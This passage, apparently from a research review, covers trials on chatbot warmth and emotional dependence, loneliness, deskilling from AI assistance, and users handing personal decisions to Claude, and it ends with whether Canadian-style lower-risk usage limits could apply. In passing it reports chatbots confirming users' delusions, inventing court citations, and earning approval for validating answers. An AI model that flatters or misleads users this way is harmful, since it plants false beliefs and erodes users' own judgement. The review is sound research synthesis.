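Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave each cigarette while enjoying it less than he used to. To measure liking, the researchers asked participants after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were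 over for the week.

People's liking for the warmer versions faded. They rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their desire for the warmer versions did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people who used them had separation distress scores 6 points higher and were more inclined, by a similar amount, to seek AI companionship in future. Because people were randomly assigned to versions, the difference in manner caused these gaps.

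Separation distress also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions. It rose slightly faster with the warmer versions, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Most of the overall rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

Most of these effects were strongest at moderate warmth, with the vector set to 0.5. At full strength, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it, perhaps because they were put off by its gushing and its descriptions of a childhood. Commercial chatbots may be close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same scale, and the typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28.

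At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and invited them to say goodbye to the chatbot in unpaid time. Forty-four per cent did. They had reported much more separation distress than those who left without saying goodbye, which suggests that the Friday ratings measured something real. However, participants with warmer versions were no more likely overall to say goodbye than those with colder ones. The rate was highest at moderate warmth but rose again for the coldest version.

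#### How many people became dependent?

Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of forming a dependency, because over the month these participants wanted the chatbot more but liked it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. There was one more case for every 11 people who discussed their emotions with a warm version instead of debating policy with a cold one.

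The classification uses the direction of the two trends, not their size, so it includes someone whose sadness on Fridays about a conversation ending rose from 10 to 12 while the chatbot became slightly less fun. Most people who fit the pattern would also have fitted it with a cold chatbot, since warmth added only about four people in every hundred. This sadness is also much milder than a widower's sleepless weekend. The trial shows that warmth produces an early ingredient of emotional dependence in ordinary people, but it did not test whether they go on to develop the full condition.

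#### No lasting benefit

Attachment would be less worrying if it did people good. Warmer versions did improve mood straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100 more than colder ones, but that advantage shrank over the month. On questionnaires covering depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social ties, people who had used warm and cold versions were practically identical after four weeks. The estimates are precise enough to exclude a benefit larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect by any usual standard in psychology. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.)

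People who discussed their emotions ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who argued about policy, but no worse than people who had only one session. Kirk and colleagues take this to mean that emotional conversations may waste an opportunity rather than do direct harm, but the comparison with the single-session group was not randomised.

### A companion chatbot against word games

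Both of these trials used general-purpose models. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested the companion chatbot Replika. It randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and checked compliance with time-stamped screenshots. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The Replika group reported a greater desire for company and support than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but not after three.

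Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued their assigned activity. Sixty-five people from each group replied. In the word-game group, 40 were still playing or had done so for a while, compared with 14 in the Replika group who had kept talking to the chatbot. Companion chatbots therefore appear to be less habit-forming than word games for people who did not seek them out. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives, but they mostly thought the effect was good.

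Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues that is closer to ordinary emotional use. The researchers assigned 89 people to talk to a general-purpose chatbot about personal matters for ten minutes a day, and 60 to use technology as usual. Attachment is easily confused with dependency, but a person can be fond of a chatbot without needing it. In the first group, attachment to the chatbot increased but dependency did not.

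### Does a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot daily for a week and rate their loneliness before and after. Average loneliness fell by about 7.6 points from 36.6. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in an earlier experiment by the same team, one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect, so the content of the conversation mattered.

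Relief right after a conversation may not last. Loneliness also gradually declined over the week among people who had no chatbot, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest this may be because the researchers' daily check-ins felt caring. In any study that gives lonely people a chatbot and finds them less lonely later, something other than the chatbot may therefore explain the change.

Longer trials have been less encouraging. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam that the researchers had designed to be an ideal friend, or wrote a short journal entry each day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely,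 and that texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Both kinds of texting took little effort, averaging eight to ten messages a day according to Gizmodo.

The largest trial found that chatbots made loneliness worse. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked, while a control group carried on as normal. The trial by Fang and colleagues lacked this comparison. Depressed mood also rose in the chatbot group, and satisfaction with life fell. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that those in the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. A trial this large can detect very small changes,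 so a significant result does not mean that people became much lonelier.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The researchers paid half of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other half to do so for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly the difference between being the 50th loneliest person in a hundred and the 54th. The 14-day group also met more people face to face. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

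Some participants said they had asked a relative for a recipe, or a colleague for ideas, instead of ChatGPT. If that is the main reason, people can end up with less company without ever treating a chatbot as a friend. But the trial has weaknesses. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out, against 14% of the others, and everyone knew which group they were in. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their results to allow for the dropouts and got similar estimates. They found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing, and the two groups' scores for problematic use did not differ significantly at the later follow-up.

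Whether chatbot users come out lonelier seems to depend on what the other group was doing.

| Trial | The comparison group | Loneliness among chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Played word games | No significant difference |
| Li | Wrote a journal entry | No better |
| Li | Texted a fellow student | Higher |
| Fréget and colleagues | Carried on as usual | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for 14 days | Higher |

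One explanation is displacement. Ten minutes of Wordle takes as much time away from other people as ten minutes of Replika, so comparing the two would hide any harm from lost company. Another is sample size, since a trial with 155 finishers will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, more than four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found over 14 days. Displacement is also unlikely to be the full explanation in France, where one short conversation a day would not take up a whole evening. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a chatbot may sometimes prolong brooding, which leaves a person less inclined to call somebody or go out.

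### Does loneliness drive use, or use drive loneliness?

Surveys that follow people over time suggest that loneliness and using chatbots for company can each increase the other. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They report that people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company, and that people who increased this use went on to report more loneliness.

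The second result is less certain. Folk and Dunn found it when they measured emotional isolation with a single question, but chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. They describe the analysis as exploratory. Following people over time shows what changed first, but an outside event, such as a bereavement, could still have led first to more chatbot use and then to deeper loneliness.

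Studies of people who already use companion chatbots find a similar link. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with few social ties who turned to companions for emotional support, but these users were also the most likely to have been unhappy beforehand. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, reports that sustained use predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. This fits the displacement explanation but does not prove it.

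The randomised trials are useful because they assigned people to use the chatbot at random, regardless of how lonely they were. Together, the French and American results make it likely that chatbot use increases loneliness. But the effect Zhao and colleagues measured is small, and lonely people seek out chatbots, so much of the gap in loneliness between heavy users and everyone else probably existed before the heavy users started. A clinician who meets a lonely heavy user should not assume that the chatbot caused the loneliness or that giving it up will end it.

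### How far do the results apply to the heaviest users?

The trials mostly studied light use by paid participants. Participants in the ChatGPT trial used it for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for under 28. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) cites a survey of Replika users who averaged two to three hours a day. That survey had only 19 respondents, but even if it overstates typical Replika use several times over, typical use would still be much heavier than use in the trials.

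The effects might grow with time, in which case the trials understate the danger to heavy users, or they might level off. Zhao and colleagues found that people gained more from stopping if they had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not if they spent more time with AI each day. Years of use may matter more than hours per day, though few people in that trial used ChatGPT as a companion.

Motive is a second difference, because a volunteer who talks to Replika because a researcher pays her has less reason to become attached than someone who downloaded it after a divorce. Fang and colleagues found that participants who had used companion chatbots before ended the month more dependent on ChatGPT than the others did. Prior use was not randomised, so these participants may simply be people who attach easily. Guingrich and Graziano, however, found that participants with poorer mental health,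 lower self-esteem and more loneliness reported no greater social effects than anyone else, but only 31 people in the Replika group fitted that description.

Recruitment can also screen out the people of most interest, those who would find a break from chatbots hardest. Zhao and colleagues accepted only volunteers willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A widower who talks to his companion chatbot every evening would probably have refused, as would most people who are distressed when their chatbot is unavailable. A trial like this can still show what ordinary users gain from a break.

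Researchers could recruit people who already spend hours a day with a companion chatbot and randomly offer half of them help to cut down. They would need to measure emotional dependence separately from loneliness, and ask people who cut down what they did with the extra time. Gradual reduction would be safer to test than a sudden stop, which might cause the distress the researchers want to prevent.

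## Does relying on chatbots weaken thinking and judgement?

Relying on a chatbot for answers can reduce what people learn. In several experiments since 2025, people who practised a task with a chatbot did worse than others when they later did it alone. There is much less evidence that people lose skills they already have.

Discussions of cognitive reliance often mix up three outcomes. The letting agent who sent out the wrong notice period accepted a wrong answer from a chatbot. Her trainee learns less than he should if the chatbot drafts every letter and he never works out a notice period himself. The agent has lost a skill if she could once work out notice periods but no longer can.

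Each outcome needs its own kind of study. To measure how often people accept wrong answers, researchers can plant errors in a chatbot's advice. To test learning, they can randomly assign people to practise with or without a chatbot, then test everyone without one. Loss of skill is the hardest to show, because researchers would have to test skilled people before they start using the tool and again, unaided, months later, and compare them with similar people who never used it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage data cover use on a huge scale but don't show what anyone has learned to do, while experiments can measure learning but only in small groups.

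### Accepting wrong answers

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. People over-rely when they adopt a wrong output or hand over a decision they should have kept. Experts do this too. In one case the paper cites, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a chatbot had invented.

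In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their users may also get out of the habit of checking the answers.

People can also err by ignoring good advice from a chatbot, so a safeguard that made them distrust everything it produced would prevent some errors and cause others.

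### Learning less

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the best-known field experiment in 2025. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without a chatbot. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took unaided. They did not realise that they had learned less. Students who used the hint version did about as well in the exam as those who practised without a chatbot.

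Adults can also learn less when they use AI for work tasks. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

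Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of trials, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. American adults worked through fraction or reading problems, and half had GPT-5 in a side panel. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers could measure persistence as well as skill.

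| Experiment | People compared | Unaided score after practice with AI | Unaided score after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 52 | 50% | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first fractions trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second trial, the researchers screened people with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

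The results for persistence are mixed. In the reading trial, people who had used AI skipped 8% of the final problems, compared with 1% for the others. In the second fractions trial, they skipped 10%, compared with 7% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

People do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so these results do not show the loss of an established skill. Participants who had copied answers had missed some practice. Liu and colleagues also suggest that ordinary effort feels harder after a run of instant answers. Some participants may simply have been annoyed at losing the chatbot, and they had little reason to keep trying because their pay did not depend on their answers.

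How people use a chatbot seems to matter more than whether they have one. In the second fractions trial, 61% of the people given a chatbot said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had practised alone. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the more diligent ones may have chosen hints, although the groups had similar scores at the start.

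A later experiment supports this explanation. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) also used fractions, but its chatbot offered guidance by default and gave full solutions only on request. Fewer than 40% of the people with ordinary access asked for one. That group as a whole scored 62% on the unaided test, against 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not significant, though the trial was too small to exclude a moderate effect. Across all groups with a chatbot, people who asked for more full solutions did worse on the test.

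Two other studies find a similar pattern. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with logic puzzles. Participants used AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked for help performed worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower growth in skill, but not among those who competed in elite contests that ban AI. These contestants may use AI differently, or they might improve anyway.

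Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of practice. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT did worse some time later, so the effect can last beyond a single session. But no trial has followed learners through years of daily use.

### Losing a skill already held

The main evidence on skills people already have comes from medicine, and concerns image-recognition software rather than chatbots. The software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the following three months, they found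 at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software.

The centres were still using AI on other patients, although news reports often presented the result as what happens when doctors lose it. The doctors may have become less watchful whenever the software was off, without losing any underlying ability. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the mix of patients changed. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate, but other differences may have lowered it. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

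A Norwegian trial did withdraw the AI software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after its use. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of patients before the software was introduced and in 30.0% after it was withdrawn. Detection did not decline significantly among either experienced or inexperienced doctors.

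Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill could disappear once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also has weaknesses. It did not count the smallest polyps, and the less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss of skill.

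*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. For chatbots, the evidence is mostly people's own accounts, such as the young programmer's feeling that their coding had begun to "atrophy". These accounts are plausible because unused skills fade, but they don't show how much skill people lose or how quickly they could recover it.

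### Handing over personal judgement

A test can show whether someone adds fractions correctly, but there is no answer sheet for whether to leave a partner. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which people might hand such judgements to a chatbot. They used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, and rated each for three risks:

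- The user might come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion.
- The user might let Claude decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person.
- The user might let Claude make personal decisions or script personal messages.

Severe cases were rare. The risk of false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two risks were severe less often, but each in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness and less than 1% of those about software.

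In one recurring pattern, people asked what to say to a romantic interest, received a complete message with instructions on when to send it, and came back for the next one, sometimes more than 50 times in a conversation. A person can do this and be happy with the result, so Sharma and colleagues describe most of what they measured as potential for harm. They also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, often acting on it. In 0.018%, they had acted in a way that seemed to go against their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

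These figures could be too high or too low. Another Claude model did the rating, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed someone who regretted a message a week later and never mentioned it to Claude.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. It was well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice or judgement and showed signs of regret. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to this kind of harm, because people usually give them before they find out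 how the advice worked out.

### What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost

One remedy is to make people think before they see the chatbot's answer, for instance by having them commit to their own first. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, review earlier experiments in which such measures reduced over-reliance but often lowered usability and satisfaction. Answering first also removes much of the time saving, because the user still has to do the task. It therefore suits a doctor reading a scan better than someone drafting a routine email.

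Explaining a chatbot's answers is less intrusive but does not reliably reduce over-reliance. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, cite studies in which explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, because they made the answer more convincing. Explanations help when they make checking an answer easier than working it out from scratch. Welzel and Vincent report better results for clickable sources, which made people less likely to accept wrong answers without making them less likely to accept right ones. They also report better results for answers that express uncertainty, though the effect depends on the wording.

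For learners, the best-supported change is for chatbots to give hints instead of solutions, as in the Turkish experiment. However, Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, and that students can get round the restriction by opening an ordinary chatbot.

Their own experiment, with 704 British adults, tested an approach that left full answers available. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short note on how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in their understanding. People who saw these notes asked for the full solution on about 12% of problems, compared with 17% for those who did not. They also solved 66% of the test problems, compared with 60%, though the evidence for this improvement is fairly weak because it only just passed a lenient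 statistical test. People who saw the notes did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

Maier and colleagues also tried giving fewer points for answers reached with more help. This made people use the chatbot less overall, but it did not significantly reduce requests for full solutions or improve test scores. People offered the points found the work more effortful than people who saw the notes. Reducing total use may therefore fail to solve the problem, because it can discourage people from asking for useful hints as much as from copying answers.

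Changing how an AI is described can also alter how much people use it. Gao and colleagues asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short personal essays with AI suggestions. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and trust, drawn from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions. The chart reduced the AI-written share of the essays by 20% on average. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values shown, so the chart may have worked as a general reminder that the AI has a slant. The experiment did not measure whether people avoided mistakes, so it is weak evidence that such a chart prevents them.

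People may not choose these measures for themselves. Welzel and Vincent cite a study in which participants preferred the more automated help because it took less effort, even though it was worse for their thinking. A hint mode that students can switch off will mostly help those who already want to learn.

### When is delegation harmless?

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that getting slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators matters little, since calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that chatbots are different because they still make errors in many areas, and because people use them for tasks that involve broad abilities, such as writing and critical reasoning, on which other abilities depend.

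As chatbots improve, the argument from errors gets weaker, at least for questions with a right answer, but the argument about broad abilities does not. A child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, however good the chatbot is, and someone who can't follow an argument can't tell when to doubt one. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They are concerned with people losing an ability they need to see their situation accurately or act on their own values, and don't count it as a loss of power when someone with GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars.

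Whether a lost skill does harm also depends on how often people have to work without the tool. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which colonoscopy software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about a fifth. The Polish doctors' original rate was 28.4%, so a similar increase would add about six percentage points with the software on. Budzyń and colleagues found a six-point fall with it off. If both figures held, patients as a whole would benefit as long as doctors used the software in more than half of procedures. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the trials overstate the gain, because the doctors in them may have performed below their usual standard when the software was off.

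By the same reasoning, the letting agent has lost little if she can no longer draft a letter from scratch, because she can nearly always get a draft. Her failure to check the notice period is harmful because a tenant may suffer for it. The risk for her trainee is that he never learns enough to notice the mistake.

A public health approach should therefore prioritize errors that hurt people, including people other than the user, and learners who fail to develop abilities they will need later. A lower score on a test ten minutes after practice is a warning sign rather than a harm in itself. But if small losses like this persist and build up in most pupils, the prevention paradox could apply, and changing the chatbots all pupils use might do more good than treating the few who rely on them most.

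## Could there be guidelines for lower-risk use?

Someone who plans to keep using a chatbot may want to know how much use is safe. Lower-risk guidelines are published advice on how much of an activity keeps the chance of harm low. Many countries have them for drinking, and Canada has had them for gambling since 2021. Nobody can yet produce a sound equivalent for chatbots, and the way the Canadian researchers set their limits shows why.

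### How Canada set limits for gambling

The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction (CCSA) announced three limits in *World's First Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines* (2021). Gamblers should spend no more than 1% of their household's pre-tax income in a month, gamble on no more than four days a month, and avoid regularly playing more than two types of game. They need to keep to all three, because someone who gambles on only one day a month can still lose their rent money.

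*The Science Behind the Guidelines*, on the project's website, explains how the guidelines were derived. The researchers used 11 population surveys from eight countries, covering more than 60,000 gamblers. In each survey, they compared how much people gambled with whether they reported harm to their finances, relationships, emotions or health. They then looked for the cut-off that best separated harmed gamblers from the rest.

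Two measures show how well a cut-off separates harmed gamblers from unharmed ones. Sensitivity is the share of harmed gamblers above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of unharmed gamblers at or below it. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the harmed gamblers but also more of the unharmed ones. Statisticians plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

The researchers took two limits from each curve. The lower limit was the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index is 0 for a cut-off that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The upper limit was the most specific cut-off that still identified at least half of the harmed gamblers.

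Combining the surveys gave a range for each measure. *Lower-Risk Gambling Limits* (Hodgins, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports that risk rises for people who gamble five to eight times a month, spend more than 1% to 3% of their income, or play three to four types of game. The published limits are at the cautious end of each range. According to *Testing the acceptability and feasibility of the lower-risk gambling guidelines in Finland* (Palomäki, Latvala and colleagues, 2024), the team chose the limits from within these ranges by looking at how quickly risk grew across each one and by asking about 10,000 people whether the limits were acceptable.

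Later research supports two of the three limits. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Lower-Risk Gambling Limits in the Canadian National Study* (2024) used similar methods to predict future harm, while the original surveys measured gambling and harm at the same time. The limits for frequency and types of game were similar, but the spending limit rose from 1% of household income to between 3.4% and 6.4%. For a household earning $6,000 a month, that is $204 to $384 instead of $60.

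*One size does not fit all* describes two earlier analyses by Dowling and colleagues that defined harm in the same way but reached different limits on gambling spending. One put the limit at about 10% of personal income and the other at between 0.8% and 1.7%. *Striving Towards National Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines* notes that studies of gambling websites' customers also produce higher limits than surveys of the whole population. A limit based on a chatbot company's records might likewise be too high, because those records cover only the company's users.

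Even a well-derived limit may do little good if people ignore it. *Applying the Canadian Low-Risk Gambling Guidelines to Gambling Harm Reduction in England* reports mixed evidence on strategies such as self-imposed limits, though Canadian research suggests that problem gamblers who set limits and keep to them suffer less harm. In Finland, Palomäki and colleagues showed the guidelines to 778 volunteers, who mostly found them clear and sensible, but gamblers at risk of problems rated them lower than others did. Heavy chatbot users may likewise think less of a limit on chatbot use than other people do.

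### The same method with invented chatbot data

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 chatbot users and find that 100 have been harmed by their use and 900 have not. They test three possible weekly limits.

| Weekly limit | Harmed users above it | Unharmed users above it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 90 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5 hours | 70 | 270 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
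| 10 hours | 55 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

With a limit of 2 hours, for example, 90 of the 100 harmed users are above the limit, so sensitivity is 0.90. Of the 900 unharmed users, 360 are within it, so specificity is 0.40. The index is the sum of the two minus 1, which is 0.30.

The index is highest at 10 hours. The Canadian rule for the upper limit also leads to 10 hours, because that limit has the highest specificity of the three and still identifies more than half of the harmed users. But 45 of the 100 harmed users fall below it, and they could wrongly conclude from the guideline that their use was doing them no harm.

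The limit would still be accurately described as "lower-risk", because about 5% of the people below it have suffered harm (45 of 855), compared with 38% of those above it (55 of 145). But users need to know that some people below the limit are harmed, and governments that this group includes nearly half of all harmed users.

The result also depends on a value judgement, because the Youden index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. With nine unharmed users for every harmed one, missing one harmed user counts as much as wrongly warning nine unharmed users. If sensitivity counted double, the weighted sum of the two would be 2.2 at 2 hours, 2.1 at 5 hours and 2.0 at 10 hours, and the best limit would drop from 10 hours to 2.

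Gambling researchers faced the same choice. *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits* explains that researchers in earlier studies weighted the two numbers equally because they had no principled reason to favour either. It also notes that the resulting limits were only moderately accurate at identifying who had suffered harm.

Equal weights are harder to defend for chatbots, because some people would lose much more than others from a false warning. Of the 1,000 users, 630 would exceed a 2-hour limit, including 540 who are unharmed. Some of them would lose nothing by cutting back, but a blind man who has a chatbot read his mail to him would lose a good deal.

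### Why nobody can justify an hourly limit yet

Researchers could not fill in the table with real numbers, because they have not agreed on what counts as harm. Even addiction, the more extreme end of the problem, is in dispute. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, Dolan (2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that the research does not show a distinct behavioural addiction to chatbots or robots. People can suffer harm without being addicted, but any limit on use would depend on how harm is defined.

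They would also need several large, representative surveys that record both use and harm, instead of the one-off questionnaires that most studies have relied on.

A limit is useful only if people who cut down become safer, and better surveys would not settle whether they do. Gambling directly causes at least one harm, since money lost on a bet can't pay the rent. Hours with a chatbot have no such direct link to harm. In the ChatGPT trial, people who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier, but they were not randomly assigned to longer use. If loneliness leads people to talk to chatbots for longer, a lonely man who cuts his use from 12 hours a week to 8 could meet the guideline and still be just as lonely.

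A limit on hours also treats activities with different risks as if they were the same. The letting agent might use her chatbot for 20 minutes a week and still send out a wrong notice period, while a novelist might spend 20 hours a week working through plots with one and come to no harm. The British trial of warm and cold versions showed that the chatbot's manner matters too. A company could therefore make an hour of use riskier by changing its model, and the limit would be out of date.

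Finally, a limit might not suit the people who most want one. Palomäki and colleagues note that the gambling guidelines may not suit people with anxiety or depression, past problems with alcohol or drugs, or a family history of gambling problems. Many people turn to chatbots for comfort because they are anxious or depressed, so a similar exception in chatbot guidelines would exclude a large share of the intended readers.

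### What might work better than hours

The Canadian gambling guidelines limit money, days and types of game, but not time, although some national studies did derive time limits of 400 to 454 minutes a year. Chatbot researchers could likewise look for measures more closely tied to harm than time.

Lost sleep is the most promising warning sign, because people notice it and can report it fairly easily. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, says that delusions in people with no previous psychological problems typically follow hours of use that displace human contact, and often sleep or even food. This is clinical opinion based on rare cases. Lost sleep would also do well in an ROC analysis partly because it is itself a harm, just as spending a tenth of one's income on bets is already a financial loss. A student who talks to a chatbot until three in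 the morning could therefore use it to recognize a problem only after the problem has begun.

The time of day when someone uses a chatbot could give an earlier warning, but it would make a poor limit on its own. Sharma and colleagues describe people who asked Claude for permission before eating or taking medicine, often several times a day and at unusual hours. But some people, such as nurses, work nights, and someone who feels unsafe at two in the morning may have no one else to talk to. Night-time use is still a reason to ask about sleep.

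Another possible measure is whether the chatbot is a person's only confidant. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of emotional dependence on companion chatbots, felt sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". In the most severe pattern of reliance that Sharma and colleagues found, people dismissed other sources of support, avoided them or mentioned none, and they worried about reaching message limits. These accounts suggest that reliance is more dangerous when people have no one else to confide in, though the Replika trial found no greater social effects among lonelier participants.

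A person's purpose in using a chatbot probably matters most for cognitive reliance, since people who ask for hints tend to learn more than people who ask for answers. The evidence is weaker for emotional reliance. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who used chatbots mainly to find information reported greater wellbeing than other users. The information seekers may have been happier to begin with, and topics assigned at random made little difference in the month-long trials.

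The limit on types of game suggests one more measure, the number of areas of life in which a person relies on a chatbot. The severe cases in the study of Claude covered medical, legal and parenting questions, work, relationships and daily routine, including "should I shower or eat first". Nobody has tested whether relying on a chatbot in more areas predicts harm. An inexpensive survey could test this by giving people a list of everyday decisions and asking which ones they would now struggle to make alone.

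### What existing advice is based on

Organisations that advise chatbot users have avoided setting numerical limits. In a November 2025 health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps, the American Psychological Association (APA) recommends that users watch for signs of over-reliance, such as preferring the chatbot to people, hiding their use or spending excessive time on it. It also recommends that they seek professional help if their use starts to interfere with life, work or safety.

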